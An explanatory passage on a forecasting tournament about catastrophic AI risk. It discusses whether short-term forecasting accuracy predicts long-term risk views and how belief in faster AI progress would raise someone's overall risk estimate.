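In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions didn't help determine whose forecasts of catastrophes to trust. When the institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, the most accurate group had much the same views of long-term risk as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero.

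Picking the people with the best short-term scores therefore wouldn't show whether to believe 0.38% or 3%. Short-term skill might still be useful for judging catastrophes, but finding out would take a record of catastrophes. The scores also came from only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so they contained a lot of luck, which would hide a weak relationship.

Other work also gives reasons not to assume that skill carries over. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, the forecasts matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the main task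 is to learn how quickly their performance declines as questions become less ordinary. It is also uncertain how quickly human forecasters' performance declines on such questions.

The public's estimates of extinction risk can also change greatly with how the question is presented, as the experiment on college graduates showed. Researchers can't test whether the public is calibrated about extinction unless people hold a belief that stays stable when the question's format changes.

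Short-term results may still matter indirectly, because views of risk depend partly on expectations of speed. If AI advances slowly until 2030, the panel's median expert sees a 2% chance that by 2100 it will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10%. Suppose someone who accepts both numbers, and ignores the cases in between, starts out thinking that rapid progress has a 20% chance. Their overall risk is

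$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%.$$

Someone might put the risk from AI at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. If the results of 2026 persuade them that rapid progress has a 60% chance, their overall estimate becomes 6.8%. Nobody has verified the 2% or the 10%, but a person who believes both figures and has underestimated AI's speed should now be more worried than before.

That applies to the panel's public and to the superforecasters, who underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did and gave a lower risk of extinction. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
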